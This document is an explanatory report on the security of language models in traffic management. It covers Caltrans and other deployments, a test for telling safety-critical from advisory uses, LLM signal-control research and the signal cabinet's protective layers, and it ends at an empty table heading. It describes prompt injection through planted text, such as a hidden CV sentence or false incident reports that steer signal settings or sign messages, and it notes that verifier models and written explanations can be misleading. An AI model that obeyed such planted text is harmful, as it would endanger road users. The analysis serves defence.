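# Cybersecurity of language models in intelligent transportation and roadside infrastructure

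## Where language models are used on the road network

An intelligent transportation system (ITS) consists of the sensors, communications and software that an agency uses to monitor and manage road traffic. In the past few years, road agencies have begun to add language models to these systems. A language model processes and produces text, and a vision-language model also takes images or video. Most of the models now in service answer staff questions about traffic data or draft documents. Researchers are testing others that operate traffic-management software or explain camera footage from intersections.

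These models pose a security problem because their input comes from outside the agency, including camera images, reports from the public and messages from vehicles. An attacker who can influence that input may be able to influence the model's answer. The possible harm depends on how the answer is used. An error on an engineer's screen is a nuisance that the engineer can catch, but a wrong command to a traffic light could injure someone within seconds.

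### From a stalled truck to a warning sign

Suppose a truck breaks down in the right-hand lane just before an intersection with traffic lights. A detector usually registers it first. Many intersections have a loop of wire in the pavement that senses the metal of a vehicle above it, while others use radar or a camera with software that finds vehicles in the picture. The detector's signal goes to a locked metal cabinet at the corner, where a computer called the signal controller decides which lights are green and for how long. If the truck has stopped on the loop, the detector keeps registering a waiting vehicle, and the controller may hold the green for that approach up to its programmed maximum, although nothing in the lane is moving. The cabinet also contains a separate device called a conflict monitor, which checks the signals going to the lamps and forces a safe state, usually flashing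 red, when it detects a dangerous combination such as green for two crossing streams.

Some intersections have a roadside unit (RSU) as well, a radio and computer that exchanges messages with vehicles and the traffic network. The general name for such messages is V2X, vehicle-to-everything communication, which covers vehicles, infrastructure, networks and pedestrians. If the truck carries a compatible radio, its messages give its position and a speed of zero, and the RSU can warn equipped vehicles approaching from behind. American agencies are still building this layer project by project. The National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which shares working practice among US road operators, held a meeting on the subject in April 2026. According to NOCoE's *V2X for TSMO Virtual Peer Exchange Report* (2026), the agenda covered three federal grant sites and a handful of state and regional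 deployments. (TSMO, transportation systems management and operations, is the profession's name for running existing roads well.)

Video and detector data also go to the traffic management centre, the control room where operators monitor roads, handle incidents and post messages to drivers. Traditionally, these centres learned of a breakdown from motorists, road patrols, operators watching camera feeds, or software that raised an alarm when a reading crossed a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 60 uses of AI at transportation agencies, describes these methods as slow and prone to false alarms and missed events. Some centres now use machine learning to help. In Missouri, software checks camera feeds for debris and for pedestrians on roads closed to them, and the catalogue gives a true-positive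 rate above 90 per cent since January 2022. In Austin, Texas, a system combines several live data streams to alert operators to likely crashes, stalled vehicles and debris. The Texas Department of Transportation reports much shorter notification times, but its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2026) does not describe the system as a language model.

An operator who receives the alarm checks the nearest camera to confirm that the truck is blocking the lane, then sends a patrol or a tow truck. The operator can then post a warning on a dynamic message sign, an electronic board beside or above the road. Changing the timing of traffic signals or ramp meters, which control how quickly cars enter the motorway, may also ease the queue. On one corridor near Nashville, Tennessee's decision support system coordinates signal timing, ramp meters, lane control and diversion routes, and changes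 message signs automatically. Egge and colleagues report preliminary results of about 9 per cent fewer crashes involving injury or death. Nothing in their description suggests that the system uses a language model, but it shows that AI software is already connected to signs and signals.

### Cloud, regional edge and roadside

An agency can process the data about the truck in several places. It can use the cloud, which means a distant data centre, usually a commercial provider's, that the agency reaches over a network. It can also use an edge node, which is a computer near the sensors that collect the data. A regional edge node might stand in a district office or a communications hub and serve many intersections. A roadside node sits in the cabinet, or on the pole with the camera, and serves one place.

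Ordinary computer vision has already moved to the roadside in pilot projects. NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025) describes a Washington State pilot in which cameras with their own processors recognise people spraying graffiti and alert the traffic management centre. A design can also combine roadside and cloud processing. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a sample application in which a vision-language model at the intersection explains the traffic situation and a coordinating program in the cloud communicates with many such intersections. Intel offers the application as a demonstration for developers, so it does not show that any city runs such a system.

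### What a language model receives

A language model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the software represents as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

What a user types is only a part of that sequence. Imagine that an operator asks an assistant why traffic has slowed near the intersection with the truck. The application around the model first writes down its developer's standing instructions, for example that answers must cite agency procedures. It adds the operator's question. It then searches the agency's records and pastes in the passages that seem relevant: a page of the incident manual, the latest detector readings, a motorist's report. If the model accepts images, a further component converts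 a camera frame into strings of numbers that take their place beside the text. Writing *s* for the instructions, *q* for the question, *d* for the retrieved documents and *m* for the messages and images, the model computes

P(next token | *s*, *q*, *d*, *m*)

and everything to the right of the bar is one sequence. The motorist's report can affect the result through the same calculation as the developer's instructions.

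Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. In a well-built database application, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text through a separate channel, so the database never executes that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this remedy does not carry over to language models because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token. Developers can label untrusted passages and train the model to give priority to the instructions. Both measures make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction, and David C thinks a complete fix like the one for databases may never come.

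The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that the model should treat as data, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV to steer the model that scores applications. The applicant has no account on the recruiter's system and only needs the model to read the CV.

An attack can do more harm when the model has tools, which are functions of other systems that it can call, such as searching a database or posting a sign message. The model requests a tool by producing text in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries out the request. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use whatever the model can use. The attacker could make an assistant that only searches records give misleading answers or leak data, and could use one with access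 to message signs to display messages to drivers.

### California's two platforms

*From Hours to Minutes* (2026), by the California Department of Technology, gives the fullest account of generative AI in daily use at a road agency. It describes two platforms run by Caltrans, the state's transportation department. The state wrote the document as a nomination for an award from the national association of state chief information officers, and the figures for speed, accuracy and saved labour are its own.

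Traffic Mobility Insights went into production in August 2025. It combines data from seven statewide systems, covering traffic volumes and speeds, crashes, lane closures, weather, highway patrol incidents, traffic equipment and the road network. It also holds nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents. Engineers type questions in plain English and get most answers in under 45 seconds, with links to the data and policy behind them. Previously they spent hours extracting and reconciling the data by hand. Staff can also apply computer vision to more than 3,000 live roadside camera feeds. A separate congestion forecast updates every 25 minutes. During wildfires and earthquakes, the platform generates evacuation routes that account for closed bridges and current road conditions.

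Incident response is more urgent than the other uses. A person makes the decision there, as in a corridor study, but a team choosing an escape route from a fire has much less time to notice a mistake than an engineer studying a corridor, who has days.

The second platform, Road Safety Insights, followed on 1 November 2025. It identifies places where pedestrians and cyclists face a high risk, using more than 30 datasets together with street-level and satellite images. A coordinating program divides the work among specialised agents, which interpret the question, retrieve data, write up findings and map the risk. The platform then produces a draft investigation digest with suggested countermeasures and citations to the department's standards. In the first two weeks, nearly 60 safety engineers entered 1,161 prompts and generated 560 drafts.

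Caltrans staff review every output of both platforms before it informs a decision. This rule is the main safeguard the state describes, but it is hard to tell from the nomination how well it works. The state estimates that it saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of labour in those two weeks, which is 560 drafts multiplied by the 20 to 30 hours that each once took to compile. This estimate does not subtract the time spent checking the drafts, and the nomination does not include the number of drafts that engineers corrected or threw out. At a June 2025 meeting that NOCoE reported, Kyle Nelson, the information security officer of Michigan's transportation department, argued that reviewers need expertise in the subject, and that having a person involved is not enough if that person only glances at the output and approves it.

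Both platforms also went through the state's risk assessment for generative AI before launch. The nomination says the assessment covered equity, bias and privacy, among other matters, but does not mention testing against hostile input.

It is not entirely clear how finished the first platform was in 2025. According to the nomination, Caltrans treated both platforms as production systems. But in an October memo, two months after the stated launch, the California Transportation Commission (2025) described Caltrans as "piloting" two large projects, one of them on Traffic Mobility Insights. The memo may have repeated older wording, or the pilot may have concerned additions to a platform already in service. By the time of the nomination in 2026, the state described both platforms as serving headquarters and all 12 districts.

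### Adoption elsewhere

Other documented production use is mostly in offices, with some in the rooms where engineers and operators monitor traffic. The evidence is largely North American. Egge and colleagues found generative AI mainly in chatbots and document work. Massachusetts, for instance, has built a chatbot that helps highway engineers navigate standard procedures. In their chapter on traffic operations, the systems that detect incidents, count vehicles or adjust signals mostly use other kinds of machine learning. At the federal level, the Volpe Center, a research arm of the U.S. Department of Transportation, developed a cloud-hosted chatbot for the department's employees that launched in 2025.

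By January 2026, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) had issued 648 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and requested 300 more, according to the detailed pages of its plan, although the plan elsewhere describes more than 940 as "deployed". Several chatbots were still in development. The department has also adopted a Microsoft product that lets staff who do not program build AI agents for their own work, so the number of applications that need a security review could grow quickly. Between October 2024 and November 2025, a departmental group assessed more than 30 AI tools and rated every one low risk, relying on people to check the output. The plan's scoring scheme for new proposals gives projects that involve safety-critical autonomous decisions the worst score for risk, which favours office uses.

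In April 2026 the Canadian traffic-technology company Miovision (2026) launched Mateo, an agent for traffic engineers that combines a language model with tools. It uses data from intersections, including the condition of the equipment, to diagnose faults and investigate complaints. It can also produce charts, maps and summaries with references to the original data. The City of Coquitlam in British Columbia tested Mateo before release, and a city representative calls it indispensable in the company's announcement. Miovision claims that it cuts investigation time by up to 95 per cent. All the functions described in the announcement are analytical, and none of them controls traffic signals.

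Egge and colleagues, whose research ended in December 2025, found no AI agents in production at any state transportation department. California's description of its own "agents" seems to contradict this finding, but the two sources may use the word differently. Egge and colleagues mean systems that choose their own steps over a long task, while the California agents appear to fill assigned roles in producing an answer or a report.

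Pilot projects are slightly closer to road operations. Minnesota is testing a generative chatbot that answers design questions about the national standards for signs and signals. A proof of concept in Lubbock, Texas, adjusts signal timing using live sensor and camera data. Texas does not say in its plan that this system uses a language model, and it lists AI processing at the roadside among "emerging applications". Laboratory work is more ambitious. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas has connected language-model agents to a state's existing traffic management system, and other researchers have tested language models as signal controllers in simulation.

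At the June 2025 meeting of 28 agencies, only 2 of 29 poll responses reported a finished AI strategy, and 13 reported none. Iowa had banned AI use that February, although teams in its transportation department had already begun to explore it. When 20 agencies and national partner organisations met in Sacramento in May 2026, they were no longer discussing whether to use AI but how to pay for, contract for, govern and staff it, according to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026). Dara Wheeler, then Caltrans's acting chief data and AI officer, listed traffic signal control ("dynamic signal phasing" for heavy traffic) among future uses of AI in a presentation that also named bid estimates and maintenance planning (Wheeler, 2025).

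## Safety-critical and advisory functions

Traffic signal control, one of the future uses on Caltrans's list, would give a language model a direct effect on the road. A safety-critical function is one whose wrong output can cause injury before a person or an independent mechanism can correct it. An advisory function informs a person or another system that is able to check the output and reject it. The same model can serve both, so an agency has to classify each use separately. Four questions help:

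1. What harm can a wrong output cause?
2. How soon can the harm follow?
3. Who or what can stop it?
4. Is that check independent of the model?

The time available before harm occurs matters only relative to the time a check takes. On a motorway, a car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres in the half-minute an operator might need to notice and remove a wrong sign message.

A check on a model's output is independent if it still works when the model is wrong or when an attacker has influenced the model's input. If an assistant reports that a stalled truck near an intersection has gone, an operator can check this independently by phoning the road patrol, but not by asking the assistant to confirm its answer. Looking at the camera feed helps only if the attacker has not tampered with it.

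The table applies the questions to six functions. Agencies set up their systems differently, so the entries describe typical arrangements. A variable speed limit is one that an agency changes with the weather or traffic and displays on electronic signs.

| Function | Possible harm | How soon | Who or what can stop it | Is the check independent? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | Help goes to the wrong place, or a blocked lane goes unnoticed | Minutes | The operator | Yes, if the operator uses a source other than the summary | Advisory |
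| Evacuation route | People drive towards a fire or a closed bridge | Minutes to hours | Emergency managers, crews on the road | Partly: managers may rely on the same closure data | Advisory only while there is time to check |
| Sign message | Sudden braking, or diversion onto an unsafe road | Seconds after posting | The operator, before posting | Yes, if the operator confirms the facts elsewhere | Advisory with approval, safety-critical without |
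| Variable speed limit | Traffic reaches fog or a queue too fast | Seconds to minutes | The operator; fixed rules in the sign software | Yes for the rules, but a permitted limit can still be wrong for the conditions | Advisory with approval, safety-critical without |
| Change to signal timing parameters | Too little time for a slow pedestrian; a delayed ambulance | From the next signal change | An engineer; the controller's fixed minimum and maximum times | Yes for the fixed times, but they allow many poor settings | Safety-critical if the change takes effect automatically |
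| Direct choice of green phase | The same harms, and a collision if nothing blocks conflicting greens | Seconds | The controller's list of permitted phases; the conflict monitor | Yes, but neither can tell whether a permitted phase suits the situation | Safety-critical |

The classification of the sign message and the speed limit changes when an agency removes the approval step, even though the model stays the same. Traffic signals are harder to classify because they can endanger people without ever showing green to two crossing streams of traffic. For example, a light can change before a slow pedestrian reaches the kerb, and a conflict monitor would not react because the combination of lights is permitted.

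### Three degrees of authority

In the most cautious arrangement, the model assists a person who keeps control of the equipment. Caltrans's platforms and Miovision's Mateo work this way, as did the models in some early research on signal timing. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 helped design a "green wave", the timing that lets a group of cars meet one green light after another along a main road. *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (2025) cites another in which ChatGPT helped novices with difficult traffic-control problems. An engineer can use a simulator to test a plan made with the model's help before drivers encounter it.

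Researchers then turned to models that make the decision themselves. The review expresses this arrangement as

*a*ₜ = π_LLM(*s*ₜ, *K*, *P*)

where *a*ₜ is the control action at time *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the traffic, *K* is embedded knowledge such as traffic rules, and *P* is the structure of the prompt. The formula has no term for a person who might reject the action.

Between these two arrangements is a design from the National University of Singapore. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, leave the choice of phase to a conventional controller and let a language model adjust that controller's settings after an incident. (A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together.) One of the two controllers they used follows a rule called max-pressure, which selects the phase *p* with the largest value of

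Σ *c*ᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

The sum covers every movement the phase allows from an incoming lane *i* to an outgoing lane *j*. The pressure *w* reflects how much longer the queue is before the intersection than after it, and the weight *c* represents how many vehicles the lane can discharge.

An incident such as the stalled truck can make this rule give the green to the wrong lane. Suppose 20 vehicles are stuck behind the truck and 12 are waiting on the cross street, the roads beyond the intersection are empty, and both weights are 1. Because 20 is greater than 12, the rule gives the green to the blocked lane, which no vehicle can leave. If the language model reads a report of the breakdown and sets that lane's weight to zero, its weighted count drops to 0 and the cross street gets the green.

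The model uses a description of the incident's time, place and type, along with the intersection's layout and examples from past incident reports. Wei and colleagues tested the design with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o in a simulation of one intersection. In heavy traffic with a crash blocking one approach, the average delay was 305.51 seconds under the max-pressure controller alone. A language model without the past reports cut the delay to 262.81 seconds, and the full design cut it to 232.33 seconds, 24 per cent less than the controller alone.

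Their test with elderly pedestrians reveals more about safety. The simulated signals gave the relevant phases at least 30 seconds of green, based on a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second. In 30 seconds, an ordinary pedestrian covers 39 metres, while the simulated elderly pedestrians, walking at 0.7 metres per second, cover 21. The table gives the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing during the green, with max-pressure as the underlying controller.

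| Arrangement | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without a language model | 29.73% | 29.73% |
| Language model with a basic prompt | 4.05% | 16.22% |
| Full design, first encounter | 84.46% | 97.97% |
| Full design, second encounter | 98.65% | 98.65% |

With the basic prompt, both models made the crossing worse than it was with no language model. The models changed only the weights on traffic lanes, and the controller stayed within its programmed minimum and maximum green times throughout. The full design did much better, but its success varied with the underlying controller. When Wei and colleagues replaced max-pressure with a controller that forecasts traffic a few steps ahead, only 39.86 per cent of elderly pedestrians finished crossing on DeepSeek-V3's first attempt.

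The full design includes a verifier, also a language model, that judges whether each new setting makes sense. It works from the same incident description as the model it checks, so a false description could mislead both. The verifier may also fail to block bad settings. The published algorithm stores the verifier's judgement in a database for use in later incidents and sends the new settings to the controller regardless, although the caption of one diagram suggests that only verified settings reach the controller. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work, and none of their experiments involved a false incident report.

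The older *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) popularised direct control, in which a language model chooses the next signal phase itself. At each decision, software counts the queueing and approaching vehicles in every lane and writes the counts as text. It adds a description of the task, some advice such as giving priority to long queues, and a list of available phases. The model writes out its reasoning and names a phase, which the software activates. Every phase on the list contains only movements that do not conflict, so the model cannot request green for two crossing streams.

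Lai and colleagues also trained a specialised model, LightGPT, on examples of GPT-4's reasoning. They reported that it outperformed nine existing control methods and ten general language models on ten traffic datasets. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, later ran LLMLight in simulation on five traffic datasets that it had not trained on. The much simpler max-pressure rule gave shorter average travel times on four of them, although on one the difference was negligible. They also gave several models written descriptions of incidents and four phases to choose from. LLMLight matched the traffic managers' recorded response in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Zou and colleagues were promoting a competing model, so their results need some caution, but they suggest that the early results did not carry over well to unfamiliar conditions.

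Research on direct control of traffic signals has continued. *CoLLMLight* lets language models at several intersections coordinate, and runs their slower reasoning separately from immediate decisions. However, according to *OracleTSC*, existing methods of training language models by trial and error to control signals are unstable and make the models only slightly better.

### Live signals in a Chinese city

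The Traffic-R1 deployment is the best-documented use of a language model with live traffic signals. Zou and colleagues write that their model controls ten connected intersections in the commercial centre of a large Chinese city, which they do not name, and that more than 55,000 drivers use these intersections each day. The model is small, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Three of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the technology company PCITECH.

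The word "controls" overstates the arrangement they describe. They call fully online control by the model "infeasible in public infrastructure due to regulatory and safety mandates", and use two slower or more restricted procedures instead. For ordinary traffic, a conventional forecasting program uses 30 days of data to predict the next day's flow. The language model turns the forecast into a signal timing plan, which experts at the traffic authority review and approve before use. By the four questions, this is an advisory function, and the experts have hours to check the plan.

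The second procedure is for incidents. Cameras and radar measure the traffic, and the model can make immediate adjustments "under expert supervision". Zou and colleagues do not say whether the expert must approve each adjustment beforehand or only watch and intervene. The difference matters for classification because the model answers in less than two seconds on average. If the expert only watches, a wrong adjustment could reach the street before anyone has read it.

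A six-week trial compared the system with manual control, alternating the two each week and measuring weekday evening peaks. With the system, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3 per cent, and the longest queue fell by 4.4 per cent. Staff time fell from just over two hours a day to just over half an hour. The trial did not include a conventional adaptive controller, so some of the gain may have come from automation in general. It also did not measure crashes, near misses or pedestrian safety. According to the paper, restrictions by the traffic authorities prevented a detailed study of instability caused by false model output.

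In a separate test on 200 written incident descriptions based on traffic departments' records, Traffic-R1 chose the response that managers had recorded as correct 85 per cent of the time. Some of its other choices may have been acceptable alternatives, but an authority that relied on this model in an emergency would still need a supervisor who regularly overrules it.

The deployment is evidence that a language model can contribute to live signal timing with people in charge. Zou and colleagues do not document any period in which their model ran an intersection alone, so the deployment is not evidence that a model can do so safely.

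### The case for treating advice as low risk

Many agencies assume that an advisory model poses little danger. The Texas group that rated more than 30 AI tools as low risk relied on people to check the output. The argument has three premises: the model cannot operate any equipment, a person checks its output, and that person can recognise an error. If all three are true, a wrong answer only wastes some time.

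Whether a model operates equipment depends on what receives its output. Even a vision-language model that only describes camera footage could change traffic signals. Wei and colleagues propose that their system could take incident descriptions from such a model, or from drivers who report through a phone app, and the description would then change the signal settings with no person in between. An agency can create a similar path by connecting an incident summary to software that posts sign messages automatically, as Tennessee's decision support system already does with other inputs. Someone has to trace where the model's text goes, and do so again whenever the agency connects a new system.

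California's rule that staff review every output still applies during a wildfire, but the review is likely to catch fewer mistakes when staff have little time to compare a route with other sources. The Chinese trial raises a related problem, because reducing staff time was one of its main benefits. If an authority achieves that reduction by giving people less time with each plan, they also have less time to find errors.

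The third premise is that the reviewer can recognise an error. The usual worry is over-reliance, because people who work with a system that is normally right may stop looking for the cases where it is wrong. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, warns that operators may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to work without it. False alarms can also distract operators and increase their mental load. These warnings are plausible, but the guidance presents them as known risks and gives no measurements from traffic control rooms. How often operators would accept a wrong answer from a language model during a real incident remains an open question.

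A model's written explanation of its decision may be less helpful than it seems. *ProcessLight* (2026), a study of language models for signal control, notes that a model can choose the right phase through wrong intermediate steps, and that training that rewards only the final choice can reinforce those steps. An operator may therefore read a fluent account of the traffic that is partly false even when the chosen phase is right. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

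There is a good reply to these objections. Review does not have to be perfect to remove most failures. The chance that a wrong output takes effect is

P(wrong output) × P(reviewer misses it, given that it is wrong)

If a model makes 15 wrong recommendations in 100, on average 1.5 get through when the reviewer catches 90% of them, and 7.5 when the reviewer catches only half. These detection rates are illustrations, since neither Caltrans nor Zou and colleagues have published real ones.

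Delay also helps, because a timing plan for tomorrow gives engineers time to run a simulation or ask a colleague, and comparing it with last week's plan may reveal an ordinary mistake. CISA recommends putting an AI system's recommendations through an organisation's existing procedure for approving changes. It also suggests training staff to confirm AI output with other sensors or their own observation, which would give the reviewer evidence that does not come from the model. According to the guidance, operators who stay involved also supply context that the system lacks and stay in practice for emergencies.

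This reply justifies treating slow, well-reviewed uses as much less dangerous than automatic control, but it is weaker against a deliberate attack. Many accidental errors are absurd enough for a reviewer to catch easily, while an attacker can choose a false report that fits the time of day and the usual traffic. A reviewer's record of catching accidental errors would therefore overstate the protection against attacks, especially if the attacker has also altered the data that the reviewer consults.

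### The European and American tests

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which under Annex III includes systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says these systems are included because a failure could endanger people's lives and health and cause appreciable social and economic disruption. It cites recital 55, the part of the Act's preamble on critical infrastructure, and gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That system's purpose is clearly protective, but signal-control software is harder to classify because it both protects road users and reduces delay.

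The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an AI system meets the revised definition in Article 3(14) if its purpose includes "preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety". An amendment to Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, optimisation and service efficiency. The European Parliament's summary says this exclusion applies only if a failure of the system would not pose health or safety risks.

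It is uncertain whether the exclusion applies to road traffic systems. DLA Piper, another law firm, says the clarification concerns AI embedded in products, which the Act regulates separately from the uses in Annex III. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also places the new Article 6 provisions on the timetable for product AI.

The same system can be a safety component under the Act and advisory under the four questions of the functional test. A European tool for planning evacuation routes would clearly be intended to protect people, so it could count as a safety component even if an emergency manager approved every route. The Commission's draft guidelines support this reading. As Cuatrecasas summarises them, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification, because only the intended purpose matters. Under the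 functional test, the same tool is advisory as long as the manager has the time and the evidence to reject a route.

Conversely, the functional test may cover a signal optimiser that the Act does not. The Singapore simulation showed that a poor choice of lane weights can leave most elderly pedestrians unable to finish crossing during the green, and the functional test would treat the product as safety-critical if those weights took effect automatically. Under the Act, a vendor could argue that its product is meant to reduce delay and has no safety purpose. An authority could respond by pointing to the consequences of failure, but it is not clear which argument would succeed.

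CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Their definition of safety expressly includes systems that "automate the flow of vehicle traffic". The guidance is voluntary and does not define a safety decision. Setting a green time for a slow pedestrian surely qualifies. Adjusting a lane weight to shorten a queue can have the same effect on the pedestrian, but the engineer who approves it may not see it as a safety decision.

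The guidance from CISA and its partners uses the Purdue model, which arranges an organisation's equipment in levels from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. On a road network, detectors and lamps would be at the lowest level, with signal controllers just above them. The guidance places language models typically at the business levels, where they might work on data exported from the control network. Caltrans's analytical platforms roughly fit this pattern, but live signal control does not. The agencies advise operators to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, and to be cautious with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The reviewed daily plans in the Chinese deployment are compatible with that advice, but its immediate incident adjustments are compatible only if the supervising expert can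 stop a wrong one before it reaches the lights.

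## The protective layer in traffic signals

When no expert stops a wrong adjustment in time, the last protections are in the signal cabinet. They are the rules in the controller's software and, behind them, the conflict monitor. Engineers designed both to contain faults and configuration mistakes, but both can also limit what a language model does to the lights. The limits hold only if the model cannot change them and the controller's software enforces them. Recent tests of three controllers found many cases in which the software did not enforce them.

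### Rules inside the controller

A controller needs a conflict table, which lists the movements that must not have green at the same time. Through traffic on two crossing streets conflicts, and turns can conflict as well. Wisconsin DOT's signal standards prohibit showing a green arrow for right turns together with one for left turns from the opposite direction, unless each stream has its own lane to turn into.

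Other rules limit how long each green lasts. The minimum green is the shortest time a green can last. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect increases the risk of rear-end crashes. The maximum green caps how long one movement can stay green while conflicting traffic waits. It limits delay and prevents a broken detector from holding the green indefinitely.

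A traffic signal shows a yellow light and usually a short red clearance before it gives the other street a green. During the red clearance, neither street has green, and the last vehicles can leave the intersection. FHWA associates well-timed yellow lights with 36 to 50 per cent less red-light running and 8 to 14 per cent fewer crashes. Pedestrians get a walk signal and then a clearance period, usually with a flashing "don't walk" signal, in which people already on the crossing can reach the other side.

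Behind these rules are two safety conditions, which Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, express in symbols. The first is that incompatible movements are never green together:

*C*ᵢⱼ = 1 ⇒ not (*G*ᵢ(*t*) and *G*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if movements *i* and *j* are incompatible, and *G*ᵢ(*t*) means that movement *i* has green at time *t*. The second condition is that the gap between one green ending and the next starting is at least the required clearance:

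*s*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ ≥ *D*ᵢⱼ

The green for movement *i* ends at time *e*ᵢ, the green for movement *j* starts at *s*ⱼ, and *D*ᵢⱼ is the clearance engineers have set for the change from *i* to *j*. *D*ᵢⱼ and *D*ⱼᵢ can differ because a car leaving one street may have further to travel before it is out of the way than a car leaving the other.

In a hypothetical example, Main Street turns green at 0 seconds, with a minimum green of 10 seconds, a yellow of 4 and a red clearance of 2. At 4 seconds, a language model requests green for Cross Street. A sound controller keeps Main Street green until 10 seconds, shows yellow until 14 and holds both streets at red until 16, when Cross Street turns green. Cross Street's green then starts 6 seconds after Main Street's ends, which exactly meets the required clearance of 4 seconds of yellow plus 2 of red.

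Now suppose faulty software leaves out the red clearance, so Cross Street turns green at 14 seconds. The two streets are never green together, so the first condition holds. But the gap is only 4 seconds, and a car that entered on the yellow may still be in the intersection when the cross traffic starts.

A pedestrian crossing alongside Main Street's traffic would lengthen the wait. With 7 seconds of walk time and 15 seconds of clearance, Main Street must stay green for 22 seconds, and Cross Street turns green at 28 seconds. The controller still grants the model's request, but only 24 seconds after receiving it.

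### The separate monitor

The conflict monitor independently checks the lights on display because the controller can fail to follow its own rules. Agencies and manufacturers use several names for this device, including "malfunction management unit", and WSDOT (2024), Washington State's transportation department, treats them as synonyms. Ning, Zhang and Remias explain in *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* that the monitor compares the lights with its own record of permitted combinations. In one common type of cabinet, that record is a removable card with wires soldered between pairs of holes. The card has 120 pairs, one for each possible pairing of 16 signal outputs. Software cannot resolder a wire, so the card would be very hard to change for an attacker who reaches the cabinet only through the network. A newer type of cabinet stores the record on a memory key instead.

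When the monitor detects a fault, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* prescribes flashing red in every direction. Florida's transportation department (FDOT, 2018) requires the signals to start flashing immediately, without a clearance interval, so even this safe state can begin abruptly for a driver with a green light. The lights keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor at the cabinet.

Agencies also have to check that the monitor works. WSDOT's technicians take it out of the cabinet, replace its card with a laboratory card, and connect it to a tester that simulates conflicting lights and power failures. They put the original card back afterwards, so a pass confirms that the electronics work but not that the card is right for its intersection. A working monitor can still be defeated, as Ning and colleagues showed in laboratory tests.

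### A field test in Michigan

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) was the first public security evaluation of a deployed traffic signal system. A Michigan road agency let the researchers try to break into the wireless network it used to operate just under a hundred signals. The radio links had no encryption, and the devices still had their factory passwords. Once the researchers were on the network, they could send commands to any intersection, and they changed the lights at will at one real intersection.

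The conflict monitor limited what they could do with this control. They report that it forces the safe state if an attacker causes conflicting green or yellow lights, or makes a yellow or red too short. It does not react to safe combinations, so an attacker could still turn every light red or make the greens very short.

An attacker could also exploit the monitor's reaction by sending a dangerous command on purpose. The monitor would prevent a collision, but the intersection would then flash until a technician arrived, and the attacker could disable intersections faster than technicians could reset them. Ning and colleagues estimate the repair time for a different attack that also requires site visits, because it disables controllers until an engineer repairs them. At an hour per controller, ten engineers would need a full working week to repair 400.

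Ghena and colleagues thought the danger would have been far greater without the monitors. They attributed this protection to conservative engineering. In contrast, software could override the electronic safety controls in a full-body scanner they had studied. An accidental fault would be unlikely to cause this, but an attacker could do it deliberately. They concluded that a failsafe must be completely isolated from any malicious software in the controller.

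The controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security". FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014), issued the same month, alerted state agencies to the findings and repeated known ways to protect the network between the control centre and the roadside. Ghena and colleagues had also advised agencies to treat that network as if it were open to attackers. Similarly, *Cybersecurity for Connected ITS Infrastructure* (2024), from the industry association ITS America, recommends "zero trust" designs, in which a device does not trust a command merely because it comes from inside the network.

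### Seventeen faults in open-source controllers

Gao and Liu examined how a controller's software handles commands and data after accepting them. They studied three controllers whose source code is public. Open Controller comes from a project of the City of Helsinki, Aalto University and a company, and was tested on real signals in 2024 and 2025. SCOPE, developed with US federal funding, pairs a main controller with a second one that checks it. Its developer reported a field test at an intersection in Orlando in 2013. The third, openTLC, has no documented field test.

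The researchers built a testing tool called TrafficVET, which extracts the safety rules from a controller's configuration and generates test inputs. It runs the original software on those inputs and checks the resulting lights with separate code, so the verdict does not depend on the controller's own checks. Three of the problems were first exposed in tests where the tool generated inputs without information about known faults. Source-code analysis and targeted tests brought the total to 17 findings, which the table groups by the least access an attacker would need.

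| Access needed | Findings | Example of an effect |
|---|---|---|
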